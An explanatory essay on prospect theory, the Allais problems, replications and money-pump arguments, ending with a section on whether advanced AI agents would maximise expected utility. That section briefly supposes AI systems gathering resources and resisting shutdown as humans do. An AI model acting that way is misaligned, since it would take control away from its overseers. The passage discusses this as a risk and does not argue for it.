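# Prospect theory and the claim that humans lack coherent utility functions

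## How prospect theory departs from expected utility

Prospect theory is an account of how people choose between options whose outcomes depend partly on chance. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in *Prospect Theory* (1979) and revised it in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). They meant it to describe what people do, whereas economists had used its rival, expected utility, both to describe choices and to advise on them. Kahneman received a Nobel Prize in 2002 for the work.

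Many writers have since taken the experiments behind the theory to show something stronger, that people have no coherent utility function at all. In arguments about artificial intelligence, some critics use this claim against the assumption that capable agents maximise expected utility. It also poses a problem for engineers who want machines to infer people's preferences from their choices. How far the experiments support the claim depends on exactly what they contradicted.

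### Expected utility and its axioms

A *prospect* is a gamble, written as a list of outcomes with their probabilities. So (4,000, .80) is an 80% chance of 4,000 and otherwise nothing, and (3,000) is 3,000 for certain. A *utility function*, u, gives each outcome a number for how much the person values it. The *expected utility* of a prospect is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

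EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

A person maximises expected utility by always choosing the prospect with the highest total. Utility need not be proportional to money. If a second thousand matters less to someone than the first, u flattens as wealth grows, and they will prefer receiving a gamble's average payout for certain to taking the gamble. Theorists have explained ordinary caution this way since the eighteenth century.

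In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over prospects fit the expected utility formula, for some utility function u, exactly when they obey four axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. Under the first, *completeness*, the person prefers one of any two prospects or finds them equally good. *Transitivity* means that if the person finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, they also find C at least as good as A. *Continuity* means that if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. The probabilities in that lottery measure B's position between A and C. For example, if a traveller is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's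 to Cardiff's.

The experiments challenge the *independence* axiom, which requires that mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, never reverse the preference between them. Suppose someone prefers a bicycle to a guitar and must choose between two tickets for the same coin toss. Both tickets give an umbrella on tails. On heads, one gives the bicycle and the other the guitar. Independence requires the person to choose the bicycle ticket, since the tickets differ only on heads and the person prefers the bicycle to the guitar. Stated this way, the axiom is hard to reject, and some philosophers argue that an agent who rejects it can lose money through a series of trades.

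### Two popular choices that no utility function allows

The French economist Maurice Allais attacked independence in 1953 with pairs of hypothetical gambles. Kahneman and Tversky pared his idea down to two questions. Their respondents were students and university faculty, who answered anonymously, on paper, with no money at stake. The amounts were in Israeli pounds, at a time when the median family took home about 3,000 a month. Ninety-five people answered each problem:

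- Problem 3: (4,000, .80) or (3,000). Here 80% took the sure 3,000.
- Problem 4: (4,000, .20) or (3,000, .25). Here 65% took the smaller chance of 4,000.

Either choice is fine by itself. To see why they clash, set u(0) = 0, which is harmless because the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, as it is for temperature. Preferring the sure 3,000 in Problem 3 means

u(3,000) > .80 u(4,000), so u(3,000)/u(4,000) > .80

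and preferring the chance of 4,000 in Problem 4 means

.20 u(4,000) > .25 u(3,000), so u(3,000)/u(4,000) < .80.

No ratio can be both above and below .80. This contradiction remains even if the person is very cautious or has some special need for exactly 3,000, because the derivation does not depend on the shape of u.

The majority choices in Problems 3 and 4 violate independence. The prospect (3,000, .25) is a 25% chance of the sure 3,000, and (4,000, .20) is a 25% chance of the 80% gamble, since .25 × .80 = .20. Problem 4 is therefore Problem 3 with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into both options, yet the majority preference reversed. More than half of the respondents violated expected utility theory on this pair, so the reversal is not just a by-product of pooling different people's answers.

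Both chances fell by a factor of four, but the drop from 1.0 to .25 evidently reduces an option's appeal more than the drop from .80 to .20. Kahneman and Tversky called the extra appeal of sure outcomes the *certainty effect*. The majority preference also reversed between two problems that offered no sure outcome. Of 66 respondents, 86% preferred a .90 chance of 3,000 to a .45 chance of 6,000 in Problem 7, yet 73% preferred a .001 chance of 6,000 to a .002 chance of 3,000 in Problem 8. In both problems, the larger prize was half as likely as the smaller one.

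Kahneman and Tversky then replaced the gains in Problem 3 with losses. Problem 3' offers a choice between an 80% chance of losing 4,000 and a certain loss of 3,000. The gamble loses 3,200 on average, but 92% chose it. Kahneman and Tversky called this mirror image of the choices over gains the *reflection effect*. It shows that a general dislike of variance and preference for certainty can't explain the choices in Problem 3, because almost everyone in Problem 3' rejected the sure loss, which had no variance and a better average.

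### The 1979 theory

Prospect theory splits a choice into two stages. In the first, *editing*, the person simplifies the options. The main step is coding, in which people sort outcomes into gains and losses from a *reference point*, usually what they own now. They also merge identical outcomes, separate out any part of a prospect that is certain, cancel whatever the options share, round off awkward numbers and discard options that are plainly worse. The order of these steps can matter. For example, someone choosing between (500, .20; 101, .49) and (500, .15; 99, .51) might first round the second part of each to (100, .50). The two prospects then differ only in the chance of 500, so the second is plainly worse. Someone who looks for plainly worse options before rounding may not notice this. Because coding depends partly on wording, describing the same final outcomes differently can also change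 the choice.

In the second stage, *evaluation*, the person scores each edited prospect and takes the highest. For a prospect with outcomes x and y at probabilities p and q, the basic rule is

V = π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y).

This has the same form as expected utility, except that the *value function*, v, replaces u, and the *decision weight*, π(p), replaces the probability. The value function applies to gains and losses instead of final wealth.

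The value function has a kink at the reference point and bends in opposite directions on either side of it. The bend reflects *diminishing sensitivity*. The step from a gain of 100 to a gain of 200 feels larger than the step from 1,100 to 1,200, and likewise for losses. In one test, 82% of 68 respondents preferred a gamble with a 25% chance of winning 4,000 and a 25% chance of winning 2,000 to one with a 25% chance of winning 6,000. When the amounts were losses, 70% of 64 respondents preferred the gamble with a 25% chance of losing 6,000. Diminishing sensitivity makes people cautious about gains and willing to gamble over losses, which accounts for part of the reflection effect. The kink reflects *loss aversion*. Losses weigh more than gains of the same size, so most people reject a coin toss for equal stakes, and reject it more firmly as the stakes rise.

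Decision weights differ from beliefs about probability. Someone can be sure that a fair coin has a 50% chance of heads and still give heads a weight below .50 when choosing. People give small probabilities too much weight. When Kahneman and Tversky offered 72 people a 1-in-1,000 chance of 5,000 or a sure 5, 72% took the chance. Offered the same choice as losses, 83% accepted the sure loss of 5. The first choice resembles buying a lottery ticket and the second buying insurance, and it is hard to explain with a curved utility function why the same person would do both. Kahneman and Tversky credit Zeckhauser with another example. Most people forced to play Russian roulette would pay far more to remove the only bullet than to reduce the number of bullets from four to three, though each purchase lowers the chance of death by one sixth.

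### Why the 1992 version weights cumulative probabilities

The 1979 rule is flawed because it can rank a prospect with many outcomes above a sure amount larger than any of its prizes. Suppose a 10% chance gets a weight of .186, as the 1992 estimates imply, and a gamble has ten equally likely prizes of 90, 91, and so on up to 99. The ten weights sum to 1.86, so the gamble's value is nearly twice that of a prize in the nineties, and the rule ranks it above a sure 100.

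Strictly, the 1979 paper covered only prospects with at most two nonzero outcomes. It also had a separate rule for all-gain prospects, which counts the guaranteed minimum (here 90) at full weight and applies decision weights only to the excess. Extended to ten prizes, that rule would prevent the result in this example. Fennema and Wakker (1997), in *Original and Cumulative Prospect Theory*, gave an example where it does not, with twenty equally likely outcomes from a loss of $10 to a gain of $180 in steps of $10. The basic rule overweights every outcome and ranks the gamble above its average, $85, in cash.

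Kahneman and Tversky knew in 1979 that unequal weighting could favour an option that is worse in every respect, a violation of *dominance*. To prevent this, they assumed that people spot and delete such options while editing. They conceded that this still allowed indirect violations, in which a person prefers A to B and B to C although C is plainly better than A.

The repair came from John Quiggin, who in 1982 proposed transforming cumulative probabilities instead of separate ones. For gains, the person ranks the prizes and gives each one this weight:

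w(chance of doing at least this well) − w(chance of doing strictly better)

In the ten-prize gamble, 99 gets w(.10) = .186, 98 gets w(.20) − w(.10), or about .075, and 95 gets about .051. The lowest prize, 90, gets 1 − w(.90), or about .288. Each term cancels part of its neighbour, so the weights sum to 1. The gamble's value is therefore an average of the values of its prizes, so it cannot be worth more than 100. People still distort the odds under this scheme, but they do so by overweighting the best and worst prizes and underweighting the middle ones.

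Cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version, applies this method to gains and losses separately, starting from the worst outcome for losses. It differs from Quiggin's model by adding a reference point, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) explains. Its predictions also differ from those of the original version. When Fennema and Wakker reanalysed experiments by the psychologist Lola Lopes that used gambles with up to seven outcomes, the cumulative version fitted better, and one experiment counted against weighting each probability separately, whatever the shape of the weighting function. But Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that the new version, unlike the original, could not explain why people sometimes choose a dominated option when the dominance is hard to see.

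### The 1992 formulas and estimates

The 1992 value function is

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses,

where λ (lambda) measures loss aversion. The weighting function for gains is

w⁺(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

and the one for losses, w⁻, has the same form with δ in place of γ. When γ is 1 the formula gives back p itself. Lower values bend it into an inverted S, steep near 0 and 1 and shallow between.

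To estimate these numbers, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions, several days apart. A computer displayed a prospect beside seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the prospect and each amount. A second set of seven amounts narrowed the range. The prospect's *cash equivalent* was the midpoint between the lowest amount the student accepted and the highest they refused. The students evaluated 28 prospects with gains and 28 with losses. Each student received $25 regardless of their choices. The researchers fitted the formulas to each student separately and reported medians of 0.88 for both α and β, 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ.

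The main finding was a *fourfold pattern* of attitudes to risk. A choice is risk-seeking if the person values the gamble at more than its average payout, and risk-averse if they value it at less.

| Probability | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| .10 or less | 78% of choices risk-seeking | 80% of choices risk-averse |
| .50 or more | 88% of choices risk-averse | 87% of choices risk-seeking |

The median answers for stakes of $100 show all four cells of the pattern. Students valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $78. They would accept a sure loss of $8 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100, but only $84 to avoid a 95% chance. Twenty-two of the 25 students individually showed the whole pattern. For gains, the median parameters imply $77 at 95%, close to the median answer, and about $10 at 5%, which is below it.

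Large real payments do not remove the overweighting of small chances. Tversky and Kahneman cite experiments by Kachelmeier and Shehata in Beijing, where students in the highest-paid condition earned about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Those students still priced a 5% chance of a prize at three times its average payout. But they showed little risk aversion at moderate and high probabilities, so the evidence for that part of the pattern is weaker. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this difference to the method, since people tend to name higher prices as sellers than their choices imply.

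To measure loss aversion, the researchers asked the students how large a gain would make an even chance of losing a given sum acceptable. The median answer was $202 for a loss of $100 and $61 for a loss of $25. A companion test linked the effect to the reference point. Starting from an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50, students wanted the gain to be $62 larger to make up for a loss that was $30 larger. When the researchers added $70 to the fixed amounts, which turned the losses into gains, students wanted only $29 more to make up for the same $30 difference.

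The formula does not capture these answers well. With the median parameters, it predicts that a gain of about $274 is needed to offset a loss of $100, not $202. Medians taken one parameter at a time need not describe any actual person, but there may be a more serious problem. Regenwetter, Robinson and Wang, in *Four internal inconsistencies in Tversky and Kahneman’s (1992) Cumulative Prospect Theory paper*, argue that at least half of the participants in the loss-aversion test violated the new theory. Tversky and Kahneman had based their own case against expected utility partly on two groups in which 53% and 46% of people violated independence. Regenwetter and colleagues observe that, by that standard, the new theory was in trouble from the start.

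### Problems 3 and 4 in the 1992 model

With the exponent at 0.88, v(4,000) is about 1,478 and v(3,000) is about 1,148. The weighting function gives w(.80) ≈ .607, w(.25) ≈ .291 and w(.20) ≈ .261, and an outcome that is certain has weight 1.

| Problem | Prospect | Weight × value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | (4,000, .80) | .607 × 1,478 | 898 |
| 3 | (3,000) | 1 × 1,148 | 1,148 |
| 4 | (4,000, .20) | .261 × 1,478 | 386 |
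| 4 | (3,000, .25) | .291 × 1,148 | 334 |

Prospect theory thus predicts the majority's choice in both problems, the sure 3,000 in Problem 3 and the chance of 4,000 in Problem 4. Choosing the sure 3,000 requires v(3,000)/v(4,000) to exceed w(.80), which is .607. Choosing the chance of 4,000 requires the same ratio to be below w(.20)/w(.25), which is about .897. The actual ratio, .776, meets both conditions. Under expected utility both limits are .80, so no ratio can meet both.

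The model also predicts the majority choice in Problem 3'. For losses, w(.80) is about .669, so the gamble scores −2,225 against −2,583 for the sure loss, and 92% of respondents chose the gamble. But the model gets Problem 7 wrong. It scores (6,000, .45) at 835 and (3,000, .90) at 817, narrowly favouring the option that 86% of respondents rejected. An exponent of 0.84 instead of 0.88 would correct this without changing the predicted choices in Problems 3 and 4.

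## Do the experiments show that people have no coherent utility function?

The claim that people have no coherent utility function can mean at least three things:

- People's choices do not maximise expected utility.
- People have no stable ranking of prospects, because their preference between two gambles depends on how someone describes them.
- People have no utility function even on reflection, after they have noticed the conflicts among their choices and had a chance to remove them.

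The majority choices in Problems 3 and 4 show only that many people do not maximise expected utility, so the other two claims need different evidence.

### A stable ranking without expected utility

With a fixed reference point, the 1992 version of prospect theory is compatible with a stable ranking of prospects. It gives every prospect a score, so the ranking is complete (it covers any two prospects) and transitive (it cannot run in a circle). Under the 1992 estimates, the sure 3,000 ranks first among the four prospects in Problems 3 and 4, followed by (4,000, .80), (4,000, .20) and (3,000, .25).

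Someone with this ranking never prefers a plainly worse prospect, because the 1992 version of the theory weights cumulative probabilities. They have a utility function in one common sense of the term, since the theory assigns each prospect a number and they choose the prospect with the highest number. But no utility function over *outcomes* produces this ranking when each outcome's utility is multiplied by its probability and the results are added. The ranking violates only one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, independence.

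The 1979 version allows more inconsistency because people simplify prospects before they evaluate them. Kahneman and Tversky noted that people may simplify the same prospect differently depending on the other options, so their preference order can vary with the context. Ignoring small differences in probability can even produce cycles. Someone might prefer A to B and B to C, each time for a slightly larger prize, and then prefer C to A because the total difference in probability is too large to ignore.

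### Opposite choices between identical outcomes

The best evidence in the 1979 paper against a stable ranking comes from two problems that differ only in their description:

- Problem 11: You have been given 1,000 on top of what you own. Choose between a 50% chance of winning another 1,000 and a sure gain of 500. Here 84% of 70 people took the sure gain.
- Problem 12: You have been given 2,000 on top of what you own. Choose between a 50% chance of losing 1,000 and a sure loss of 500. Here 69% of 68 people took the gamble.

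For someone whose initial wealth is W, both problems offer a choice between W + 1,500 for certain and an even chance of W + 1,000 or W + 2,000. This conflict is more fundamental than the one between Problems 3 and 4, where a single ranking of prospects can fit both choices. Here, no ranking based on final outcomes can fit both choices, even if it violates independence, because it would have to place the sure option both above and below the gamble.

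Prospect theory predicts both majority choices if people count gains and losses from their wealth after the initial gift. With the 1992 estimates, the theory values the sure gain in Problem 11 at 237 and the gamble at 184. In Problem 12, it values the sure loss at −534 and the gamble at −446. The theory can therefore describe a stable ranking only while the reference point stays fixed, and the change of wording between these two problems moves it.

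Different people answered the two problems, so the data do not show that any individual reversed their choice. But if the two groups were alike, at most 31% of people would take the sure option in both problems, and at least 53% would take it in Problem 11 but gamble in Problem 12.

The description of probabilities also affects people's choices. In Problem 10, people faced a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending at once with nothing. Before the game began, they had to choose whether they would get 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000 if they reached the second stage. Overall, the options were a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, as in Problem 4. Yet 78% of 141 people chose the 3,000, compared with 35% in Problem 4. They apparently ignored the first stage, which both options shared, and answered as if they faced Problem 3. In this format, the majority choice matches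 the one in Problem 3, as independence requires. Whether people violate the axiom thus depends partly on how the experimenter presents the gamble.

### Can a finer description of outcomes restore the utility function?

A defender of expected utility can reply that Problems 11 and 12 have different outcomes. A person reaches 1,500 by gaining 500 in Problem 11 and by losing 500 in Problem 12. If the person cares about this difference, a utility function can assign the two outcomes different numbers, and the choices no longer conflict.

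The same reply works for Problems 3 and 4. Suppose winning nothing feels worse after turning down a sure 3,000. Let the utilities be 1 for 4,000, .75 for 3,000, 0 for ordinary nothing, and −.50 for nothing after refusing a sure 3,000. The gamble in Problem 3 is then worth .80 × 1 − .20 × .50 = .70, which is less than the .75 for the sure 3,000. In Problem 4, the chance of 4,000 is worth .20 and the chance of 3,000 is worth .1875. With these utilities, both majority choices maximise expected utility.

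However, this method can fit any behaviour, so it doesn't help predict a person's next choice. If an outcome can include the act of choosing it on a particular occasion, a utility function can assign 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. Even someone who chooses by tossing coins maximises such a function.

Describing outcomes more finely also makes utility harder to measure. The von Neumann–Morgenstern method places an outcome on the utility scale based on how the person ranks lotteries that contain it. Placing "nothing after refusing a sure 3,000" would require the person to consider lotteries with that outcome as a prize, including lotteries where there was no sure 3,000 to refuse.

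A more modest version of the reply allows finer descriptions only where the person cares about the difference. Kahneman and Tversky said that, strictly speaking, value depends on both a person's starting wealth and the change from it. They compared a person's attitude to money to a book in which each page shows the value function at one level of wealth. A utility function over starting points and changes would still make predictions, but it would not remove probability weighting, and it would treat the wording in Problems 11 and 12 as something that matters to the person. Whether it does matter depends on whether they would stand by both answers after seeing that the final amounts are identical.

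### Do the patterns replicate?

Ruggeri et al. (2020) put 17 of the 1979 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, with the amounts updated and converted to local currency. Unlike in 1979, every participant answered every question. Twelve of the 13 contrasts between questions replicated in the pooled data, although most effects were smaller than in 1979. The effects of describing outcomes as gains or losses and of splitting a gamble into stages appeared in all 19 countries, which strengthens the case against a stable ranking. The reflection effect, the reversal of preferences when losses replace gains, was the least reliable, replicating in 73% of tests across questions and countries.

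In the replication, people split almost evenly on Problem 4, where 65% had chosen the chance of 4,000 in 1979. The certainty effect still replicated, because more people chose the sure 3,000 in Problem 3 than chose the chance of 3,000 in Problem 4. But an even split is weaker evidence against expected utility than a reversed majority. Problem 4 cuts both probabilities to a quarter of those in Problem 3, which also cuts the difference in expected utility to a quarter. Someone who maximises expected utility with random errors could therefore choose the sure 3,000 fairly reliably in Problem 3 and choose almost at random in Problem 4.

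But errors of this kind cannot produce opposite majorities, and the majorities in Problems 7 and 8 remained opposed. Across all the contrasts, prospect theory could account for 91% of people's pairs of answers, while expected utility could account for about 44%.

The replication does not settle the dispute over loss aversion. Some critics attribute the same behaviour to a bias towards the status quo, and Ruggeri's team acknowledged that their survey could not separate the two explanations. But the reversal between Problems 11 and 12 does not depend on loss aversion, because in Problem 12 the coefficient λ multiplies the scores of both options and so does not affect their order.

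### Are the patterns preferences or mistakes?

People in many countries could all be making the same mistake. If so, their choices would be a poor guide to what they want, and they might still have coherent utility functions.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this possibility by taking the risk out of lotteries. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 boxes containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box opened at random. In the "mirror" version, they would receive the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which in this example is a certain $22.50. Attitudes to risk can't justify valuing the mirror version at any other amount.

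Participants nevertheless overvalued mirrors of unlikely gains and undervalued mirrors of likely ones, with the opposite pattern for losses. The pattern was about as strong as for lotteries. They also showed apparent loss aversion in mirrors that could not produce a loss at the relevant amounts. People who showed these patterns more strongly in mirrors also tended to do so in lotteries. Oprea concluded that the patterns are largely mistakes, made because lotteries are hard to value, and that they reveal little about people's tastes for risk.

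Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data, and Simonsohn summarised their work on the blog Data Colada. They found that 75% of participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the 25% who made none, the median valuation of a mirror was its true value, while median valuations of lotteries followed prospect theory. Of all participants, 21% gave an incoherent ranking, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

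Simonsohn also explained how confusion could produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. A 10% mirror is worth $2.50, near the bottom of the response scale, so most random answers are too high. Most random answers for a 90% mirror are too low, because it is worth $22.50, near the top of the scale. Careless participants would therefore seem to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

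Oprea (2025) replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the result depended on using medians. Among participants with no comprehension errors, mean valuations of mirrors still departed from the true values in the direction of prospect theory, and about three quarters of all departures went that way. The comprehension questions were also meant to train participants, who made fewer errors as they received feedback, so an early error did not prove lasting confusion. The correlation between individuals' errors in mirrors and in lotteries remained about as strong in the group with no comprehension errors.

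Both descriptions of the data are accurate. At least half of the valuations in the error-free group were about right, and the rest leaned towards what prospect theory predicts. But careless answers on a bounded scale would lean the same way, so this doesn't show that a shared difficulty in valuing lotteries and mirrors caused the errors. Carelessness could also explain the correlation, since a person who is careless with one kind of question is likely to be careless with the other.

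Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepted that people can show the patterns in riskless choices but rejected Oprea's conclusion. Kahneman and Tversky never presented the patterns as rational. They wrote in 1979 that departures from expected utility led to "normatively unacceptable consequences", and they based the value function on how people perceive changes in things like brightness and temperature. Finding the patterns in riskless choices therefore supports their account.

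Wakker also objected to Oprea's use of "preference" for the ranking that matters to a person's welfare. Economists usually mean the ranking that a person's choices reveal, mistakes included. Kahneman and Tversky had already said that the patterns are not true preferences in Oprea's sense, and the experiment does not show that they are not preferences in the usual sense. The results from mirrors do not undermine the evidence about what people actually choose, but they do bear on whether people would endorse those choices.

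### Three tests for mistakes give three answers

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of identifying improvable choices in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. It called a choice improvable if someone with the same information and goals, but perfect ability to work out the best option, would choose differently.

In the main experiment, 999 people chose between a sure amount and a chance of $30. In other questions, the researchers divided the probability of winning by five for both options, much as Problem 4 reduces the probabilities in Problem 3. Expected utility theory implies that this should not change people's choices, but people chose the safer option less often in these questions. The researchers used three tests to check whether this drop was a mistake.

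| Test | Sign of a mistake | Drop in safer choices | Implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | The person misstates the prizes or probabilities | 15 points with correct answers, 8 with errors | The drop is not a mistake |
| Confidence | The person reports confidence below 50 out of 100 | 19 points in confident choices; a 15-point rise in the others | The *absence* of a drop is a mistake |
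| Comparison with mirrors | The same pattern appears without risk | 17 points with risk, 14 without | The drop is a mistake |

Bernheim and colleagues then found problems with each test. When they used the comprehension test on riskless questions, where one answer is objectively better, it failed to flag about a quarter of the wrong choices. People also often had low confidence for reasons other than a suspected mistake. When asked in a follow-up to explain their doubts about risky choices, people's main reason in half of the cases was that the option they had chosen was risky.

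The comparison with mirrors failed mainly because people mistook riskless questions for risky ones. The drop was 23 points when they made this mistake and only 4 when they recognised that there was no risk. In another experiment, which used a format close to Oprea's, people who made no comprehension errors showed a 16-point drop with risk and none without it. These results support Banki and his co-authors' view that confusion produced much of the pattern in mirrors. Confusion is a poor explanation for the pattern in lotteries, however, because that pattern was at least as strong among the people who understood the task best.

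The experiments show only that none of the three tests is a reliable way to determine whether the risky choices were mistakes, so the choices may still have included some. They also did not cover framing, so they leave open whether people would call their answers to Problems 11 and 12 a mistake.

### What people do when they notice a conflict

Kahneman and Tversky wrote in their 1979 paper that people normally correct such anomalies once they realise their preferences are inconsistent, but often have no opportunity to discover the inconsistency. On this view, people accept the axioms as standards of consistency, but their choices fall short of them.

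Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this idea with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Participants first saw six axioms, including independence and transitivity, presented as simple rules illustrated with coloured circles. For each rule, they decided whether to have a choice made for them according to the rule or to choose for themselves, knowing this could affect their pay. They then chose between lotteries picked to provoke violations. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

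About 85% of participants accepted a given axiom. To check that they were not simply agreeing with the experimenter, the researchers had also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to A. Only about 10% accepted these. Yet accepting an axiom did not make people more likely to obey it. Of those who accepted independence, 75% violated it, and 43% of those who accepted transitivity violated that. Of those who accepted the rule of always making the same choice between the same two lotteries, 46% broke it, so people's choices are somewhat unstable even when the options do not change.

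When participants saw the conflicts, they changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, dropped the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict in place in 37%. "Normally" therefore overstated how often people correct such anomalies, at least under these conditions. But people who resolved a conflict were three to four times as likely to give up their choices as to give up the axiom. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people violate the axioms because they have considered and rejected them.

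The revisions may not have come from better understanding. In a shorter online experiment on independence, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people with lower scores on a test of reflective thinking were *more* likely to bring their choices into line with the axiom. Some of them may have deferred to the rule because it looked authoritative. The 37% of conflicts that people left unresolved could reflect indifference, fatigue or a real wish to keep both the rule and the exception.

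Someone who corrects individual conflicts is also still far from having a utility function over everything they care about. Even a sincere correction can go either way, because independence requires the answers to Problems 3 and 4 to match but does not determine which answer to change. Someone who switches to the gamble in Problem 3 now values 3,000 at less than .80 of the utility of 4,000, while someone who switches to the 3,000 in Problem 4 now values it at more than .80 of that utility. Both people started with the same answers and removed the conflict, but they now have different utility functions.

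## What human incoherence implies about advanced AI agents

Many people violate expected utility, and some keep doing so after they notice the conflict in their choices. Critics of the assumption that capable AI will maximise expected utility use this as a counterexample. Their argument has four steps:

1. Humans are highly capable agents.
2. Humans do not maximise expected utility.
3. So an agent can be highly capable without maximising expected utility.
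4. So advanced AI need not maximise it either.

The experiments support step 2, and step 3 follows. Step 4 also follows if "advanced" means about as capable as a person and "need not" means only that such an AI is possible. But one example of a capable agent is weak evidence about most capable agents, and even weaker evidence about agents far more capable than the example.

Step 4 is also less reassuring than it may seem. People worry about expected utility maximisers mainly because these agents might gather resources and resist shutdown. Humans gather resources and defend their lives without maximising expected utility, so an AI could do the same.

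### Four hypotheses about utility functions

The forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* separates four hypotheses that people in these debates often leave unstated:

- **AGI utility:** the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will behave as if it maximises some utility function.
- **ASI utility:** as AI becomes far more capable than people, it will behave more and more as if it maximises one.
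- **Human utility:** a utility function is often a useful model of people's preferences for AI safety research, despite the experiments.
- **Coherent extrapolated volition:** given enough time and resources to reflect, a person's values would converge on some utility function.

Human incoherence counts most directly against the AGI hypothesis, which concerns agents about as capable as humans. The post suggests that the pressure to maximise expected utility grows with capability, so someone can accept humans as a counterexample for early AGI and still expect superhuman AI to come close to maximising it.

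The human utility hypothesis is only that the model is useful, so whether it is true depends on how much precision a task needs. The hypothesis about reflection is harder to test, because choices people make without reflecting can't refute it. When their choices conflicted with the axioms, Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants gave up the choices more often than the axioms. This is mild evidence for the hypothesis about reflection, but the participants had only a short session to reconsider a few lotteries.

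### Why a machine might remove what people keep

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) offered an explanation of human incoherence that would not apply to advanced AI. He called an agent exploitable if it can lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, burning fuel without ending up better off.

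Competitors profit from an agent's inconsistent preferences, so markets and natural selection push agents towards consistency. But this pressure acts only on weaknesses that some competitor is currently exploiting. If nobody exploits the Allais pattern, people can keep it indefinitely. A self-improving AI could inspect its own design for every possible weakness, including ones that no rival has found. Omohundro argued that it would want to remove them all if doing so did not take too many resources, and that in the limit it would behave like an expected utility maximiser.

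If this is right, we should expect incoherence from humans, who can't rewrite themselves, but it tells us little about agents that can. The argument holds only if violating expected utility theory exposes an agent to losses.

### A money pump for the Allais choices

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, devised an example in which the Allais pattern costs money. It uses two pairs of gambles:

- 1A is $24,000 for certain, and 1B is a 33/34 chance of $27,000.
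- 2A is a 34% chance of $24,000, and 2B is a 33% chance of $27,000.

Most people prefer 1A to 1B but 2B to 2A. Like the choices in Problems 3 and 4, these preferences violate independence, because 2A is a 34% chance of 1A and 2B is a 34% chance of 1B. Suppose someone with these preferences would pay a penny to act on each of them. A switch with settings A and B determines their prize, and it starts at A.

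1. Before noon, the person considers the whole game. At noon the seller will roll a hundred-sided die, and any number above 34 ends the game with no prize. If the game continues, then at 12:05 setting A pays $24,000 and setting B gives a 33/34 chance of $27,000. Overall, setting A amounts to 2A and setting B to 2B. The person prefers 2B and pays a penny to move the switch to B.
2. At noon the die shows 12, so the game continues.
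3. Before 12:05, the choice is between a certain $24,000 and a 33/34 chance of $27,000. The person now prefers A and pays a second penny to move the switch back.

The switch is back where it started, and the person is two cents poorer. If the die had ended the game, they would have lost one penny, also for nothing.

This version works only on someone who doesn't look ahead. A person who knows the rules can predict that they will move the switch back, so they have no reason to pay the first penny. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) accepts this point and requires that a money pump work even on an agent who knows every offer in advance. His pump for independence meets this requirement. In the version for Yudkowsky's gambles, the switch starts at B, and before noon the seller offers to lock it there for a penny. If the person refuses and the game continues, they can move the switch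 to A for free.

The person foresees that they would move the switch. Refusing the lock therefore leads to 2A, while buying it leads to 2B minus a penny, which they prefer. So they pay for the lock, although they could have had 2B for free by refusing it and leaving the switch alone.

### How an agent that keeps to a plan escapes

An agent can avoid this loss by making the best plan at the start and keeping to it, which philosophers call *resolute choice*. A resolute agent refuses the lock and leaves the switch at B, so it never pays the seller, even though it violates independence and would take the certain $24,000 at 12:05 if it were facing that choice afresh.

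Resolute choice conflicts with what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the assumption that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. By 12:05 the chance that the die would end the game has passed, so on this assumption it should no longer matter. Gustafsson considers six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all. If the agent still prefers the $24,000 at 12:05, it acts against its preference by leaving the switch alone. If making the plan changed its preference, it escaped the money pump only by giving up the preferences that the pump was meant to discredit. And if it values keeping to a plan as an end in itself, it cares about a past decision after the reasons for it have gone.

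These objections are about what is rational, whereas the dispute about AI is about what systems will do. Engineers could build a program that computes a plan once and then carries it out, and this kind of money pump would not work on it, whether or not philosophers would call it rational. So at least one kind of capable agent could violate independence without being exploitable.

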